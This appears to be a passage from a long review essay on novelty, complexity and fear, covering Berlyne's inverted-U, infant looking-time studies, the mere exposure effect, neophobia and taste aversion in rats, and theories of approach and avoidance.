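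In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert (2018) tested music at the very novel end of the range. Listeners heard one extreme piece and one moderately unusual piece once a week for three weeks. On Berlyne's theory, repetition should move very novel music back towards the peak of the curve. Ratings of the moderately unusual piece fitted the inverted U, but those of the extreme piece did not. For 32 percent of listeners, liking for the extreme piece stayed near the bottom of the scale. Chmiel and Schubert concluded that the model might not hold for extreme music. Its defenders could reply that three hearings were too few, or that a change from intense to ordinary dislike would not show in the ratings because both would get the lowest mark.

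### What averages create and hide

Most of these results describe groups, and a group's average can follow a curve that no member's taste follows. In this invented example, four listeners rate music at five levels of complexity.

| Complexity | A | B | Average of A and B | C | D | Average of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
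| 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Averaging people's ratings can create a peak that none of them has. Person A always prefers more complexity and person B always prefers less, yet their average rating follows an inverted U, because as complexity increases, A's liking rises more and more slowly while B's falls faster and faster. If both people's ratings followed straight lines, the average would be a straight line. Averaging can also flatten peaks that everyone has. Persons C and D each have a clear favourite level of complexity, and each one's ratings vary by five points, but their average varies by only one.

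Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, found a case like that of A and B. Thirty people rated 144 computer-generated patterns, and the averaged ratings formed an inverted U. The researchers then used a computer program to group people with similar ratings. In one group liking fell as the patterns became more complex, and in the other it rose.

*Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019) analysed 353 people's ratings of 25 song excerpts and found that average liking barely changed with complexity, with no significant linear trend or curve. When the listeners were divided into two groups, the groups showed opposite trends that nearly cancelled out in the average. For each standard deviation of complexity, liking rose by 0.28 standard deviations in one group of 190 people and fell by 0.26 in the other group of 163.

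The exact number of groups is uncertain. The researchers compared only divisions into two or more groups, so their method would have split the listeners even if tastes varied smoothly. They also formed the groups from the same liking ratings they then plotted against complexity, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between groups. But other experiments found similar disagreements. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, most people favoured either orderly patterns or randomised ones. Van Geert and Wagemans describe research on fractal images in which preference rose with complexity for some people, fell for others and peaked in the middle for a third group.

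Some individuals may have an inverted U even if people in general do not. Gold and colleagues found a negative squared term, which means the curve bends downward, for 31 of 43 listeners in the first study and 23 of 27 in the second. If no listener's curve really bent, about half of the terms should have been negative by chance. But a curve can bend downward without reaching a peak, and surprise explained on average only 12 percent of the variation in each person's ratings in the first study. A better test would give each person many stimuli, including very simple and very complex ones, and check whether that person's ratings rise and then fall.

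### Dislike without danger

These experiments provide little evidence about the part of the Wundt curve that matters most for neophobia, where hedonic value falls below zero. Marin and colleagues' scales for beauty and liking started at "not at all", and the scale in Gold and colleagues' first study started at "very little", so the lowest rating may mean either indifference or disgust. Marin and colleagues' pleasantness scale extended to "very unpleasant", but its ratings did not follow an inverted U.

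An experience can be very unpleasant without being frightening. Someone who hates a piece of music does not usually expect it to hurt them. Dislike does not always keep people away either. Wohlwill's students asked to see the most complex pictures more often than pictures they liked better. A neophobic sparrow does nearly the opposite when it avoids food it wants because something strange is beside it.

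A decline in ratings of harmless stimuli as complexity increases shows that people can dislike complexity without being in danger, but not that fear caused the dislike. A steady rise would not show that the same people would approach a complex object that might injure them. To study fear, an experimenter would have to keep complexity the same, change the apparent risk, and measure whether the person or animal still approaches.

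## Preference for the familiar and preference for the new

Showing someone the same picture twice makes it less novel but no less complex, so experiments on repetition can separate novelty from complexity, which change together in many studies of art and music. A familiarity preference means favouring something already met over a comparable new thing, and a novelty preference is the reverse. Neither is a measure of fear, since a toddler who picks an old teddy bear over a new one may be at ease with both.

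### Looking, choosing and liking

Psychologists measure preference in three ways and often treat them as equivalent. Looking time is how long someone looks at a thing, choice is which of two things they take, and liking is how pleasant they find a thing. These measures can give different results, as looking time and liking did for Wohlwill's students. A driver may stare at a wrecked car without enjoying the sight.

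Infants can't rate what they like, so researchers mostly watch their eyes. In *What’s in a look?*, Aslin (2007) calls some variant of looking time the most common behavioural technique for studying infants. A reported preference usually means only that the infants looked at something longer. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that a longer look could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish these.

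Looking also carries very little risk. Infants tend to be bolder on a parent's lap, and from there they can stare at a strange object without going near it, whereas a sparrow has to approach the object to reach its food. A wary infant might even look longer than a relaxed one.

### Hunter and Ames's model

The most influential account of infants' preferences is a model that the psychologists Hunter and Ames published in 1988. In their model, an infant who has only partly taken in a stimulus keeps looking at it rather than at a new one, because there is more to learn from it. Once the infant has fully taken it in, the new stimulus offers more to learn, and the preference switches. The switch comes later if the infant has had less time with the stimulus, is younger, or faces a harder task, such as taking in a more complex stimulus.

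Hunter and Ames gave no way to calculate when the switch should happen, but a simple formula captures the idea:

progress = viewing time × learning speed ÷ complexity

Suppose the preference switches when progress reaches 1. An infant with a learning speed of 0.1 per second would switch after 10 seconds with a pattern of complexity 1 and after 20 seconds with one of complexity 2. An older infant who learns twice as fast would switch after 5 and 10 seconds.

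Good evidence supports the effect of age. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* describes an experiment by Rose and colleagues with infants of 5, 7 and 12 months. On each trial the infants saw two stimuli side by side, one that stayed the same throughout and one that changed. Older infants needed fewer trials before they consistently looked longer at the changing one. But an infant can come to prefer novelty slowly without ever having preferred the familiar, so this result doesn't establish the first half of the model.

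### Explaining either result afterwards

Nobody has an independent measure of how much an infant has taken in. Suppose infants study a pattern for 20 seconds. If they then look longer at a new pattern, a researcher can say they needed less than 20 seconds to learn the old one. If they look longer at the old pattern, the researcher can say they needed more time, and if they show no preference, that they were near the switch from preferring the old pattern to preferring the new one. Every outcome fits the idea that infants prefer a pattern until they have learned it, because the researcher infers the learning time from the outcome.

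Raz, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts*, give the example of a 2009 study in which Johnson and colleagues tested whether infants could learn rules governing sequences of shapes. Eight-month-olds preferred novelty in one condition, eleven-month-olds preferred the familiar in three others, and four conditions gave no significant result. Age alone should have produced the opposite pattern. Johnson and colleagues attributed the results to some mixture of harder rules and faster learning in older infants. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

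A preference in either direction shows that the infants could tell the old sequences from the new ones, which is often all a researcher wants to know. The problem arises when someone also draws conclusions from which sequences the infants preferred.

The model can still fail a test that varies exposure while keeping the infants and the stimuli comparable. If infants preferred a new pattern after 10 seconds of viewing and the old one after 20, no choice of learning time would make the model fit the result.

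### Testing for the early familiarity preference

Raz and colleagues varied exposure within each child. They showed 66 infants, aged seven to ten months, cartoon animals that moved for three seconds at a time. After up to nine showings, each infant saw either the same animal or a new one and could look for as long as a minute. Infants preferred the new animal after many showings but did not prefer the familiar one after a few. Adding another group, for a total of 103 infants, did not change these results.

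An experiment with 64 children aged three to five had a similar result. The children met a series of "monster friends" on a laptop and pressed a key when they wanted to move on. After seeing a monster just once, they spent longer on a different monster than on the same one again.

Hunter and Ames's model could still be right if a few seconds is enough to take in a cartoon animal, because the early phase would then have already passed. But this is an ad hoc defence, like the previous one.

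A preference for the familiar is also hard to explain in theory. *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation* notes that most statistical measures of how informative a thing is only fall with experience, so a learner seeking information should always prefer the new thing. Its model adds the learner's need for the information, meaning how often it is likely to be useful. Seeing a thing repeatedly suggests that it will turn up again, which makes it more worth learning about. Suppose the information left to gain falls from 10 to 8 to 3 over three encounters, while the need for it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8. Multiplying the two gives 2, then 4, then 2.4, so interest rises before it falls.

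ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, has designed a much larger test. Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023), in *ManyBabies 5*, plan to study at least 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months old in about 40 laboratories. Each infant looks at a computer-generated figure or pattern for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then sees it beside a new one of equal complexity for a total of 10 seconds. The score is

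novelty preference = time on the new item ÷ time on both items

A score above 0.5 means the infant looked longer at the new item. Kosie and colleagues predict that the score will rise with viewing time and age, and be higher for simple stimuli than for complex ones. They have not published results. In June 2026, McMillan and colleagues gave results for the network's first four projects but said that this one was still in progress.

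All three predictions could come true without any infant preferring the familiar. If scores averaged 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60 after 5, 10 and 15 seconds, novelty preference would rise with viewing time as predicted, but the average would never have favoured the familiar item. Averages of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56 would support the whole model, so the level of the scores will matter as much as how much they rise.

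### Too predictable and too surprising

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) calculated how surprising each event should be to infants instead of guessing what the infants had learned. In their first experiment, seven- and eight-month-olds watched a screen rise and fall in front of a spot that sometimes held a toy. A computer model estimated the probability of each event from the events before it and converted that probability into bits of surprise, as Gold and colleagues later did for melodies.

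For example, suppose the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, and the model's counts started at one appearance and one absence. Another appearance then has a probability of 11/12 and a surprise of 0.13 bits, while an absence has a probability of 1/12 and a surprise of 3.6 bits. Infants were more likely to look away from events at either extreme. They were most likely to keep watching when the surprise was about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 0.42.

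The effect in this experiment was small and barely significant (*p* = 0.049). A second experiment, in which toys popped out of three boxes, gave stronger evidence. A one-standard-deviation increase in the squared measure of surprise multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05 in the first experiment and by 1.43 in the second, with the order in which the toys appeared also controlled for.

Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on what they already know or can't yet learn. This explanation resembles Dember and Earl's theory of pacers and doesn't depend on fear. A missing toy is no threat, and an infant who sensed danger would have a reason to keep watching. The finding concerns single events in a stream, so it doesn't confirm that infants first prefer a familiar stimulus as a whole and later turn to a new one.

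### Repetition and liking in adults

The best-known evidence that adults prefer the familiar comes from Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He showed students nonsense words he said were Turkish, characters that looked Chinese, and photographs of men's faces, each between 0 and 25 times. The students guessed that the words and characters they had seen more often had more positive meanings, and expected to like the men whose faces they had seen more often. Nothing pleasant accompanied the items, so repetition alone seems to produce what psychologists call the exposure effect.

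The finding that infants stare at new things need not conflict with the finding that adults like familiar ones, because the infant experiments measure looking and the adult experiments measure liking. Zajonc argued that turning towards a new thing may be a sign of liking it less, since an animal has to find out whether the thing is dangerous.

Montoya and colleagues, in *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (2017), combined 268 curves of liking against exposure from 81 articles. On average, liking rose with the number of exposures and the curve bent downwards, which they describe as consistent with an inverted U. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. As with music, the curve can bend downwards without eventually falling, so the average curve alone is weak evidence that people tire of what they have seen too often. Berlyne's 1970 experiments provide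 more direct evidence, because simple images lost their appeal with repetition.

Whether people prefer the familiar or the new depends on the kind of thing as well as the number of exposures. In a 2010 paper on visual preference judgments, Park, Shimojo and Shimojo repeatedly paired one unchanging picture with a succession of new pictures of the same kind and asked adults which they preferred. People increasingly favoured the familiar picture when the pictures were faces, favoured the new ones when they were natural scenes, and had no strong bias when they were geometric figures. The difference between faces and scenes remained when the researchers turned the pictures upside down or reduced them to line drawings, so simple visual features are unlikely to explain it.

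This makes it hard to say whether people generally prefer novelty. An experimenter who used only faces would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only landscapes. Park and colleagues suggested that faces and scenes may differ in biological importance, or that pictures within one category may vary more than those within the other. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

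### Harmless or easy to process

Zajonc later proposed that people come to like a familiar thing because they have met it repeatedly and nothing bad has happened, which would make the exposure effect a fading of neophobia. The main alternative explanation is that people process a thing more quickly and easily when they have met it before, find that ease pleasant, and attribute the pleasure to the thing itself.

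Neither explanation requires people to remember the earlier exposures. In 1980, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular octagons at people for a thousandth of a second each. When people later saw pairs of octagons, they correctly identified the one they had seen before 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing, but they preferred it to the new one 60 percent of the time.

People can like something more because it is easy to perceive, even when experience has not taught them that it is safe. Rolf Reber, Piotr Winkielman and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1998 that people found shapes prettier when they stood out more clearly from the background. The participants had no more experience of the clear shapes being harmless than of the faint ones, so learned safety cannot explain the difference. The result does not show that ease of perception causes the whole exposure effect.

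Some evidence on mood favours the safety account. In 2010, Marieke de Vries and colleagues put some people in a sad mood and others in a happy one, then had them judge patterns of dots. The sad participants preferred familiar patterns, while the happy ones did not. If people take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong, they should find familiar things more reassuring. But the happy participants may also have had less to gain from the small pleasure of processing a familiar pattern easily.

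Neither explanation easily accounts for Park and colleagues' results. Repetition should make a landscape easier to process and confirm that it is harmless, just as it does for a face, yet people preferred new landscapes. Familiarity could matter more for faces because a stranger may be dangerous and a photograph of a hillside is not. But that difference doesn't explain why people preferred new landscapes to familiar ones, which requires something else, such as boredom or curiosity.

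The safety account has an advantage over ease of processing in explaining how an animal decides whether to approach. House sparrows grew less wary over a series of different objects, which ease of processing cannot readily explain because the birds had no practice at processing each new object.

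## Fear of new objects and new foods in rats

For a rat living among people, an unfamiliar object may be a trap and an unfamiliar food may be poison. Rats often leave poisoned bait uneaten, and four different behaviours can cause this.

| Behaviour | What sets it off | What the rat does | Must the rat have been ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of new objects | An object in a familiar place that used to be empty | Keeps away from the place | No |
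| Wariness of new food | An unfamiliar taste or smell | Eats only a little at first | No |
| Conditioned taste aversion | A taste that came before an illness | Avoids that taste | Yes |
| Bait shyness | A bait that made the rat ill without killing it | Refuses that bait | Yes |

Conditioned taste aversion is a kind of learning, and bait shyness is the refusal it produces when the food was a poisoned bait. Neither is neophobia, because the rat already knows the food it refuses. Researchers use "neophobia" for both avoidance of new objects and wariness of new food, but rats stay away from an object they fear, while they still approach a food they are wary of and eat some. Wallace and Barnett suspect that people came to equate the two because some early experiments put a new object near the food and measured how much less the rats ate.

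### An object where there was none

The zoologist S. A. Barnett measured rats' avoidance of new objects by the drop in their eating in 1958, in the paper that named it neophobia. Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula list his experiments among several that found laboratory rats less neophobic than wild ones. But a rat may eat less because it refuses to go near the object or because it goes there but has lost its appetite, and a drop in eating doesn't show which.

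To record movement separately from eating, Wallace and Barnett kept wild-caught black rats one at a time in a cross-shaped maze, with food in one arm and water in another. Every evening they closed those two arms for five hours and opened the other two, where light beams recorded each visit. In the first experiment, 16 rats had about a week to get used to a small metal object in each open arm. The researchers then put a different kind of object in one arm every day for 12 days. The rats entered that arm as promptly as before, although they had to touch the object to get past it and so could have noticed the change. In the second experiment, eight rats had a week with both arms empty before an object appeared in each. Most then took longer to enter, and in some rats the delay lasted for the rest of the experiment. But once a rat had gone in, it returned as often and stayed as long as it had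 when the arms were empty.

Wallace and Barnett offer two explanations. Rats may avoid a place when the total change passes some threshold, much as in Berlyne's theory, and adding a new object to an empty arm may be a bigger change than replacing an old object with a new one. Or rats may respond only when an object appears where there was nothing. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with an earlier finding by the zoologist Phil Cowan. He found that a new object in an area black rats had never visited did not interfere with their exploration, even though everything there was new and the total novelty was therefore greater than in a familiar arm.

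The distinction also explains why some experiments seem to disagree. Several laboratories reported that brown rats avoided a new food or water container that replaced an old one. But those rats had the container for only a short time each day, so the new one appeared in a spot that had been empty for almost 24 hours.

### From the first taste to refusal

According to Modlinska and Stryjek, a rat that approaches a new food stretches out its neck, touches the food with its whiskers and sniffs it before taking the usual small sample. If nothing bad happens, its intake usually settles within a day or two, Clapperton (2006) reports in *A review of the current knowledge of rodent behaviour*, a survey for New Zealand's conservation department. If the rat falls ill within several hours, it avoids the food from then on.

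Sampling a new food protects a rat only if the first meal is large enough to make it ill but too small to kill it. Suppose 1 gram of a bait causes illness and 4 grams cause death. A rat that eats 1.5 grams falls ill, recovers and refuses the bait afterwards. A more cautious rat that eats 0.5 grams feels nothing, so it may come back the next night, eat 5 grams and die.

Clapperton cites an experiment in which wild brown rats, offered several unfamiliar foods, did not sample them in a way that would help to identify a poisonous one. A rat that eats three new foods in one night and falls ill hours later has to connect the illness with the right food.

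### Garcia's experiments

The psychologist John Garcia discovered how rats make this connection while studying low doses of radiation. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes how the doses seemed to have little effect except that the rats drank less, and only in the radiation chamber. The bottles there were plastic and those in the home cages were glass, so Garcia suspected that the water tasted different. When he added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats' drinking fell sharply.

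Garcia and his colleague Robert Koelling then tested whether rats connect illness with any signal that comes before it or mainly with tastes. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), thirsty rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and their licking set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided mainly the sweet taste, while rats that had been shocked avoided mainly the light and noise.

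This crossover is evidence against two simpler explanations. If the taste had been easier to notice than the light and noise, both groups should have avoided the taste more. If illness had been a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both signals more. Garcia (1981) later recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found that shock made the rats avoid a size while illness made them avoid a taste.

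The experiments had no control groups, however, so the results could have had another explanation. Domjan had found that a sick rat is temporarily warier of any new flavour, whether or not that flavour came before the illness. Garcia's rats went through several rounds of training, so illness in one round might have made them more sensitive to taste in the next.

Domjan and his student Van Miller ruled this out in 1981. They gave each rat a single training session with either a light or a sweet taste, then made some rats ill and shocked the others. A day later, each rat received the treatment it had not yet had, so all of them had experienced both illness and shock by the test on the sixth day, long after any passing sensitivity had worn off. The rats almost completely stopped drinking when the spout gave a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded shock. The researchers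 found no sign of learning when a taste had preceded shock or a light had preceded illness.

According to Domjan, taste aversion is the only kind of learning that researchers have found to work over delays of four to six hours. Learning over such long delays would be of little use if a rat connected illness with anything it had met in the meantime. In the six hours after a meal, a rat sees and hears many things but may taste only a few, so connecting illness with taste leaves fewer possible causes.

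The aversion can affect where a rat goes as well as what it swallows. Miller removed the drinking spout and recorded how long rats spent near its usual position. Rats that had fallen ill avoided the spot if the spout had given them the sweet taste, but not if it had only switched on a light. A rat that has survived poisoning may therefore avoid the bait box, and an observer who sees only the avoidance could mistake it for fear of a new object.

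### What rats learn from one another

A rat can reduce the risk of a new food by finding out what other rats have eaten. In experiments that the psychologist Bennett Galef reviews in *Norway Rats' Communication About Foods and Feeding Sites*, a "demonstrator" rat eats a food and then spends time with an "observer" that has not tried it. Afterwards, the observer has a much stronger preference for that food. The effect can reverse an aversion the observer has learned from being poisoned.

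A rat that has eaten a food carries a signal on its breath that leads other rats to prefer that food. Galef, Mason and colleagues (1988), in *Carbon disulfide*, detected carbon disulphide on rats' breath and moistened an unfamiliar food with it. Rats exposed to this food later preferred it, as did rats that had encountered the food on the fur of an anaesthetised rat. The smell of the food combined with carbon disulphide seems to be enough, without the other rat doing anything.

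Most attempts to show that rats learn about dangerous foods in the same way have failed. In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats* (1983), Galef, Wigmore and Kennett let observers meet demonstrators that had just eaten a new food and received an injection that made them ill. They found no sign that the observers learned to avoid the food. Galef and Whiskin later had each observer meet a healthy and an ill demonstrator together, one of which had eaten cinnamon-flavoured food and the other cocoa-flavoured food. Over the next 22 hours, observers ate as much of the cinnamon food when the ill rat had eaten it as when the healthy rat had. Rats also do not seem to mark toxic food as a warning to others. Galef, Pretty and Whiskin found no evidence of such marking in the five experiments of *Failure to find aversive marking of toxic foods by Norway rats*.

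The evidence is mixed on whether rats learn flavour aversions from each other. Clapperton cites two papers from the 1980s that suggest a healthy rat can learn from a sick companion to avoid a flavour. Kuan and Colwill reported a similar effect in 1997, but Galef and Whiskin's results cast doubt on it. If rats do learn such aversions, the effect is much harder to produce than socially learned preferences are.

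A wild rat may run little risk by ignoring a companion's health. A rat that has eaten a fast, deadly poison doesn't come home, so most of the breath that other rats smell comes from animals whose last meal was harmless. Ignoring a companion's health would be dangerous only with a poison that lets a rat return to the burrow apparently healthy.

### Getting rats to eat poison

A pest controller has to get a lethal dose into a rat before the rat learns to refuse the bait. One method, pre-baiting, is to put out harmless bait until the rats eat it freely and then add the poison. *Bait shyness, a study in rat behaviour* cites a 1938 paper from Hawaii on pre-baited feeding stations, so the method was in use before the Second World War. In the earlier example, a rat used to the bait might eat 5 grams on the first poisoned night and die before it could learn to avoid it. Pre-baiting works less well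 if the poison has a taste, because the rat then meets a new flavour.

Pre-baiting also gives rats time to get used to the container, which can matter more than the food. Clapperton describes an experiment in which captured brown rats ate more poisoned bait from a familiar container than ordinary food from a new one. Rats usually start eating a new food by the end of the first night, but they may avoid a new container for several days.

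The other method is to delay the illness. Anticoagulants such as warfarin, difenacoum and brodifacoum stop blood from clotting, and the rat usually dies of internal bleeding some days after it starts eating the bait. That is far longer than the four to six hours over which rats learn taste aversions, and by then the rat has eaten many other meals. A proposal to coat faster poisons in tiny capsules also aims to delay the symptoms. Social learning may also make a slow poison more effective. A rat that ate the bait an hour ago returns to the colony looking healthy, and the smell of the bait on its breath should make its companions more willing to try it.

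But a slow poison can't kill a rat that never enters the bait box. Clapperton reports 1996 calculations by Inglis and colleagues, who estimated how long brown rats would take to eat a lethal dose from familiar and new containers. A new container raised the estimate from one day to two for brodifacoum, and from one day to 14 for difenacoum. Brodifacoum is more potent, so a rat may eat enough of it in a few hesitant visits.

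It is often unclear why rats survive a poisoning campaign. Some are genetically resistant to anticoagulants and can eat the bait and live. On New Zealand's Ulva Island, researchers could say only that the rats showed either bait shyness or resistance. Weighing the bait would help to tell these apart, because only resistant rats keep eating it. Clapperton also reports that rats that have survived poisoning are more neophobic than rats that have never encountered poison. Surviving may have made them warier, or the less wary rats may have died.

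### Whether wild rats fear everything new

Wild rats are clearly not afraid of new places, although people often describe them as afraid of anything unfamiliar. Wallace and Barnett think wild rats may be briefly cautious of new places at first.

The evidence on new food is mixed. The Warsaw farm rats hesitated only briefly over spiced pellets. In a preliminary experiment, Modlinska and Stryjek offered the colony one spiced pellet and two plain ones each evening. The rats took the spiced one last in 11 of 15 trials, compared with the five expected by chance, so they clearly noticed the change. But Modlinska and Stryjek saw no cautious sampling, and concluded that rats in a highly changeable environment do not show food neophobia.

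The recordings don't fully support that conclusion. The rats carried every pellet out of the box and ate none on the spot. They could have nibbled the spiced pellets cautiously in their burrows or stored them for later, out of sight of the cameras. The experiment measured taking rather than eating, so it could have missed cautious tasting, the main sign of food neophobia.

The link with a changing environment is also uncertain. The owner often moved hay, furniture and farm equipment, and the rats lived on fruit, vegetables, compost, horse feed and dog food. But nobody had poisoned or trapped them for four years, so they had little recent reason to fear new food. Modlinska and Stryjek did not study a second colony in a more stable place, and they acknowledge they can't be sure the changes mattered.

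Two experiments in Tokyo give better evidence on new objects. Koizumi, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2019), in *Novel objects elicit greater activation in the basolateral complex of the amygdala*, tested five wild brown rats from a city park in their home cages. The researchers put two plastic dolls at each rat's preferred end of the cage and recorded the rat for 20 minutes. The park rats spent less time in that area than they had without the dolls, while laboratory rats spent more. Koizumi, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2021), in *Existence of wild brown rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, repeated the test with five wild rats from the Tsukiji wholesale market. The dolls made no detectable difference to where these rats spent their time.

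A test of only five animals could easily miss a modest effect. The 2021 experiment also compared the market rats with laboratory rats, not directly with the park rats. A significant result in one group and none in another does not by itself show that the groups differ. Still, the market rats are a reason to doubt that every wild brown rat strongly avoids new objects.

### Domestication, local history or the test

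Domestication can explain why laboratory rats differ from wild ones. In *Species Specific Behavioural Patterns (Digging and Swimming) and Reaction to Novel Objects*, Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula (2012) compared a common laboratory strain with captive rats of recent wild descent. The wild-type rats were much more neophobic and seldom went into traps. Koizumi and colleagues cite other work in which the descendants of wild rats stayed neophobic after generations in captivity, which suggests that much of the difference is inherited. In *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, Schweinfurth (2020) argues that wild and domesticated rats differ only in degree, since domesticated rats still show the full range of wild behaviour. Domestication can't explain a difference between the park and market rats, however, because both groups were wild.

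Test methods explain some of the other disagreements. In earlier experiments, researchers placed new objects in one of three compartments of a familiar apparatus, and wild rats did not spend less time there. Koizumi and colleagues point out that the rats may have had no reason to visit that compartment anyway, so there were few visits for fear to prevent. In Wallace and Barnett's maze, only the delay before the first entry revealed any avoidance, so counting later visits would have missed it. The Warsaw results need not conflict with Barnett's, because the farm rats found altered food in a familiar bowl rather than a new object. Differences in method do not explain the Tokyo results, because the researchers used the same procedure, cages and dolls in both experiments.

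That leaves local history as the most plausible explanation. When residents report rats in a Tokyo park, health authorities cull them until none seem to remain. At the market, staff tolerated rats, and two culls a year removed only about a quarter of them. Heavy culling could quickly make a population wary if wariness is inherited and protects against traps and poison. In a hypothetical colony of 50 bold and 50 wary rats, a severe cull that kills 80 percent of the bold rats and 40 percent of the wary ones leaves 40 survivors, 75 percent of them wary. A light cull that kills 30 percent of the bold rats and 20 percent of the wary ones removes a quarter of the colony, and only 53 percent of the survivors are wary. Between light culls, bold rats may also get more food and better nests.

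Other populations fit this account. Clapperton reports that brown rats on two New Zealand islands, isolated from people for many generations, did not appear neophobic. Koizumi and colleagues cite experiments in which trapped animals from two non-pest Australian species showed no neophobia.

Even so, nobody has shown that culling caused the difference in Tokyo. Rats in different parts of a city are often genetically distinct, so the market rats might descend from a few founders that happened to be bold. Infection with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* may also reduce neophobia. If culling did cause the difference, it could have acted through learning rather than inheritance. Researchers could separate these possibilities by breeding rats from both sites in the same laboratory and testing offspring that had never encountered a trap. A difference that persisted in the offspring would suggest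 that it was inherited, but not that culling caused it. To show that, researchers would need to compare many sites with different histories of pest control.

The market rats also differed from the laboratory rats, which went up to the dolls and explored them. Koizumi and colleagues propose that each rat has separate drives to approach and to avoid, and that both were weak in the market rats. A single scale from fear to curiosity would not distinguish these rats from ones that are strongly drawn to the dolls and equally afraid of them.

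## Fear and curiosity as separate motives, and the tests that measure them

The idea of separate drives to approach and to avoid is much older than the Tokyo experiments. In 1955 the psychologist K. C. Montgomery proposed that novelty arouses curiosity and fear at once, and that an animal's behaviour depends on which is stronger. In the 1960s M. S. Halliday and David Lester argued that fear alone could explain both behaviours, because mild fear makes an animal investigate a new thing and strong fear makes it keep away.

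### What should happen when fear falls

Suppose fear ranges from 0 to 6. With curiosity fixed at 6, a simple version of Montgomery's theory is exploration = 6 − fear. A simple version of the Halliday-Lester theory is exploration = fear × (6 − fear), which is greatest when fear is moderate. The two columns below are in different units, so only the direction of change matters.

| Fear | Exploration with two motives | Exploration with one motive |
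|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

If a drug lowers an animal's fear from 5 to 3, Montgomery's theory and Halliday and Lester's both predict more exploration. If the drug instead lowers fear from a moderate 3 to 1, Montgomery's theory predicts more exploration and Halliday and Lester's predicts less.

Reducing fear through experience is a less useful test than reducing it with a drug, because a place usually becomes less interesting as it becomes less frightening. If fear falls from 5 to 1 while curiosity falls from 6 to 1, Montgomery's theory also predicts less exploration. A drug avoids this problem only if it doesn't change curiosity or make the animal sleepy.

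Much of the evidence fits both theories. Montgomery found that rats explored raised alleys without walls less than enclosed ones, but both theories predict little exploration when fear is high. In *Preference for familiar versus novel stimuli*, Sheldon (1969) put rats in a strange environment where they could approach something familiar or something new. They preferred the familiar thing at first and the new one once they were used to the surroundings. When Sheldon then made the situation more novel, their preference tended to shift back. Halliday and Lester could explain the first shift by saying that the rats' fear had fallen from high to moderate. Phil Russell reviewed the animal research and concluded that the evidence largely fitted the two-motive theory, and that some apparent support for the Halliday-Lester theory was equivocal.

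### Advancing, stopping and retreating

An animal often walks towards a strange object, stops short and backs away. In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller explained such behaviour by proposing that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow stronger near the goal, but avoidance grows faster. Judson Brown measured both tendencies in 1948 by putting rats in harnesses and recording how hard they pulled. Hungry rats pulled towards food with a force of about 57 grams near it and 41 grams farther away. Rats that had received shocks at the end of the alley pulled away with about 200 grams near that end, but only about 2 grams farther off.

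Suppose an animal is at distance *d* from a new object, and its tendency to approach is 10 − *d* while its tendency to avoid is 16 − 3*d*. At a distance of 5, approach is 5 and avoidance is 1, so the animal advances. At a distance of 3, both equal 7 and it stops. If it goes any closer, avoidance is stronger and it turns back. The table shows how the stopping point moves when one tendency changes.

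| Situation | Approach | Avoidance | Stopping distance | Strength of each tendency there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 − *d* | 16 − 3*d* | 3 | 7 |
| The object suddenly moves | 10 − *d* | 20 − 3*d* | 5 | 5 |
| A calmer animal | 10 − *d* | 14 − 3*d* | 2 | 8 |
| A more curious animal | 12 − *d* | 16 − 3*d* | 2 | 10 |

An animal that has stopped at a distance of 3 from the object retreats to 5 when the object moves. The calmer animal and the more curious one both stop at 2, although the curious one is more afraid there. Distance, like latency, therefore can't show whether an animal is less afraid or more curious, but a researcher could confine both animals at the same distance and compare their stress hormones.

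Applying the gradients to a goal that is merely new is an assumption. Brown's rats had already learned about the food or the shock, and curiosity about an unknown object may not grow stronger as the animal gets closer in the way that hunger for known food does.

### The open field

An open field is a large walled arena with no shelter. An experimenter puts a rat or mouse inside for several minutes and records how far it moves, how long it spends in the centre, how often it rears up and how many droppings it leaves. Rats in a new environment spend most of their time beside walls or objects that give some protection, according to *Security, Information, and Memory Determine Locomotor Exploration in Rattus Norvegicus*. Researchers therefore usually treat more time in the centre as a sign of low anxiety.

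Archer (1973), in *Tests for emotionality in rats and mice*, reviewed the evidence for the older scores, droppings and movement. Brighter light and more noise made animals leave more droppings and move less, as expected if both scores reflect fear. In many experiments, animals that left more droppings also moved less, but the correlation was fairly low. Ranking the same animals by droppings could therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by movement.

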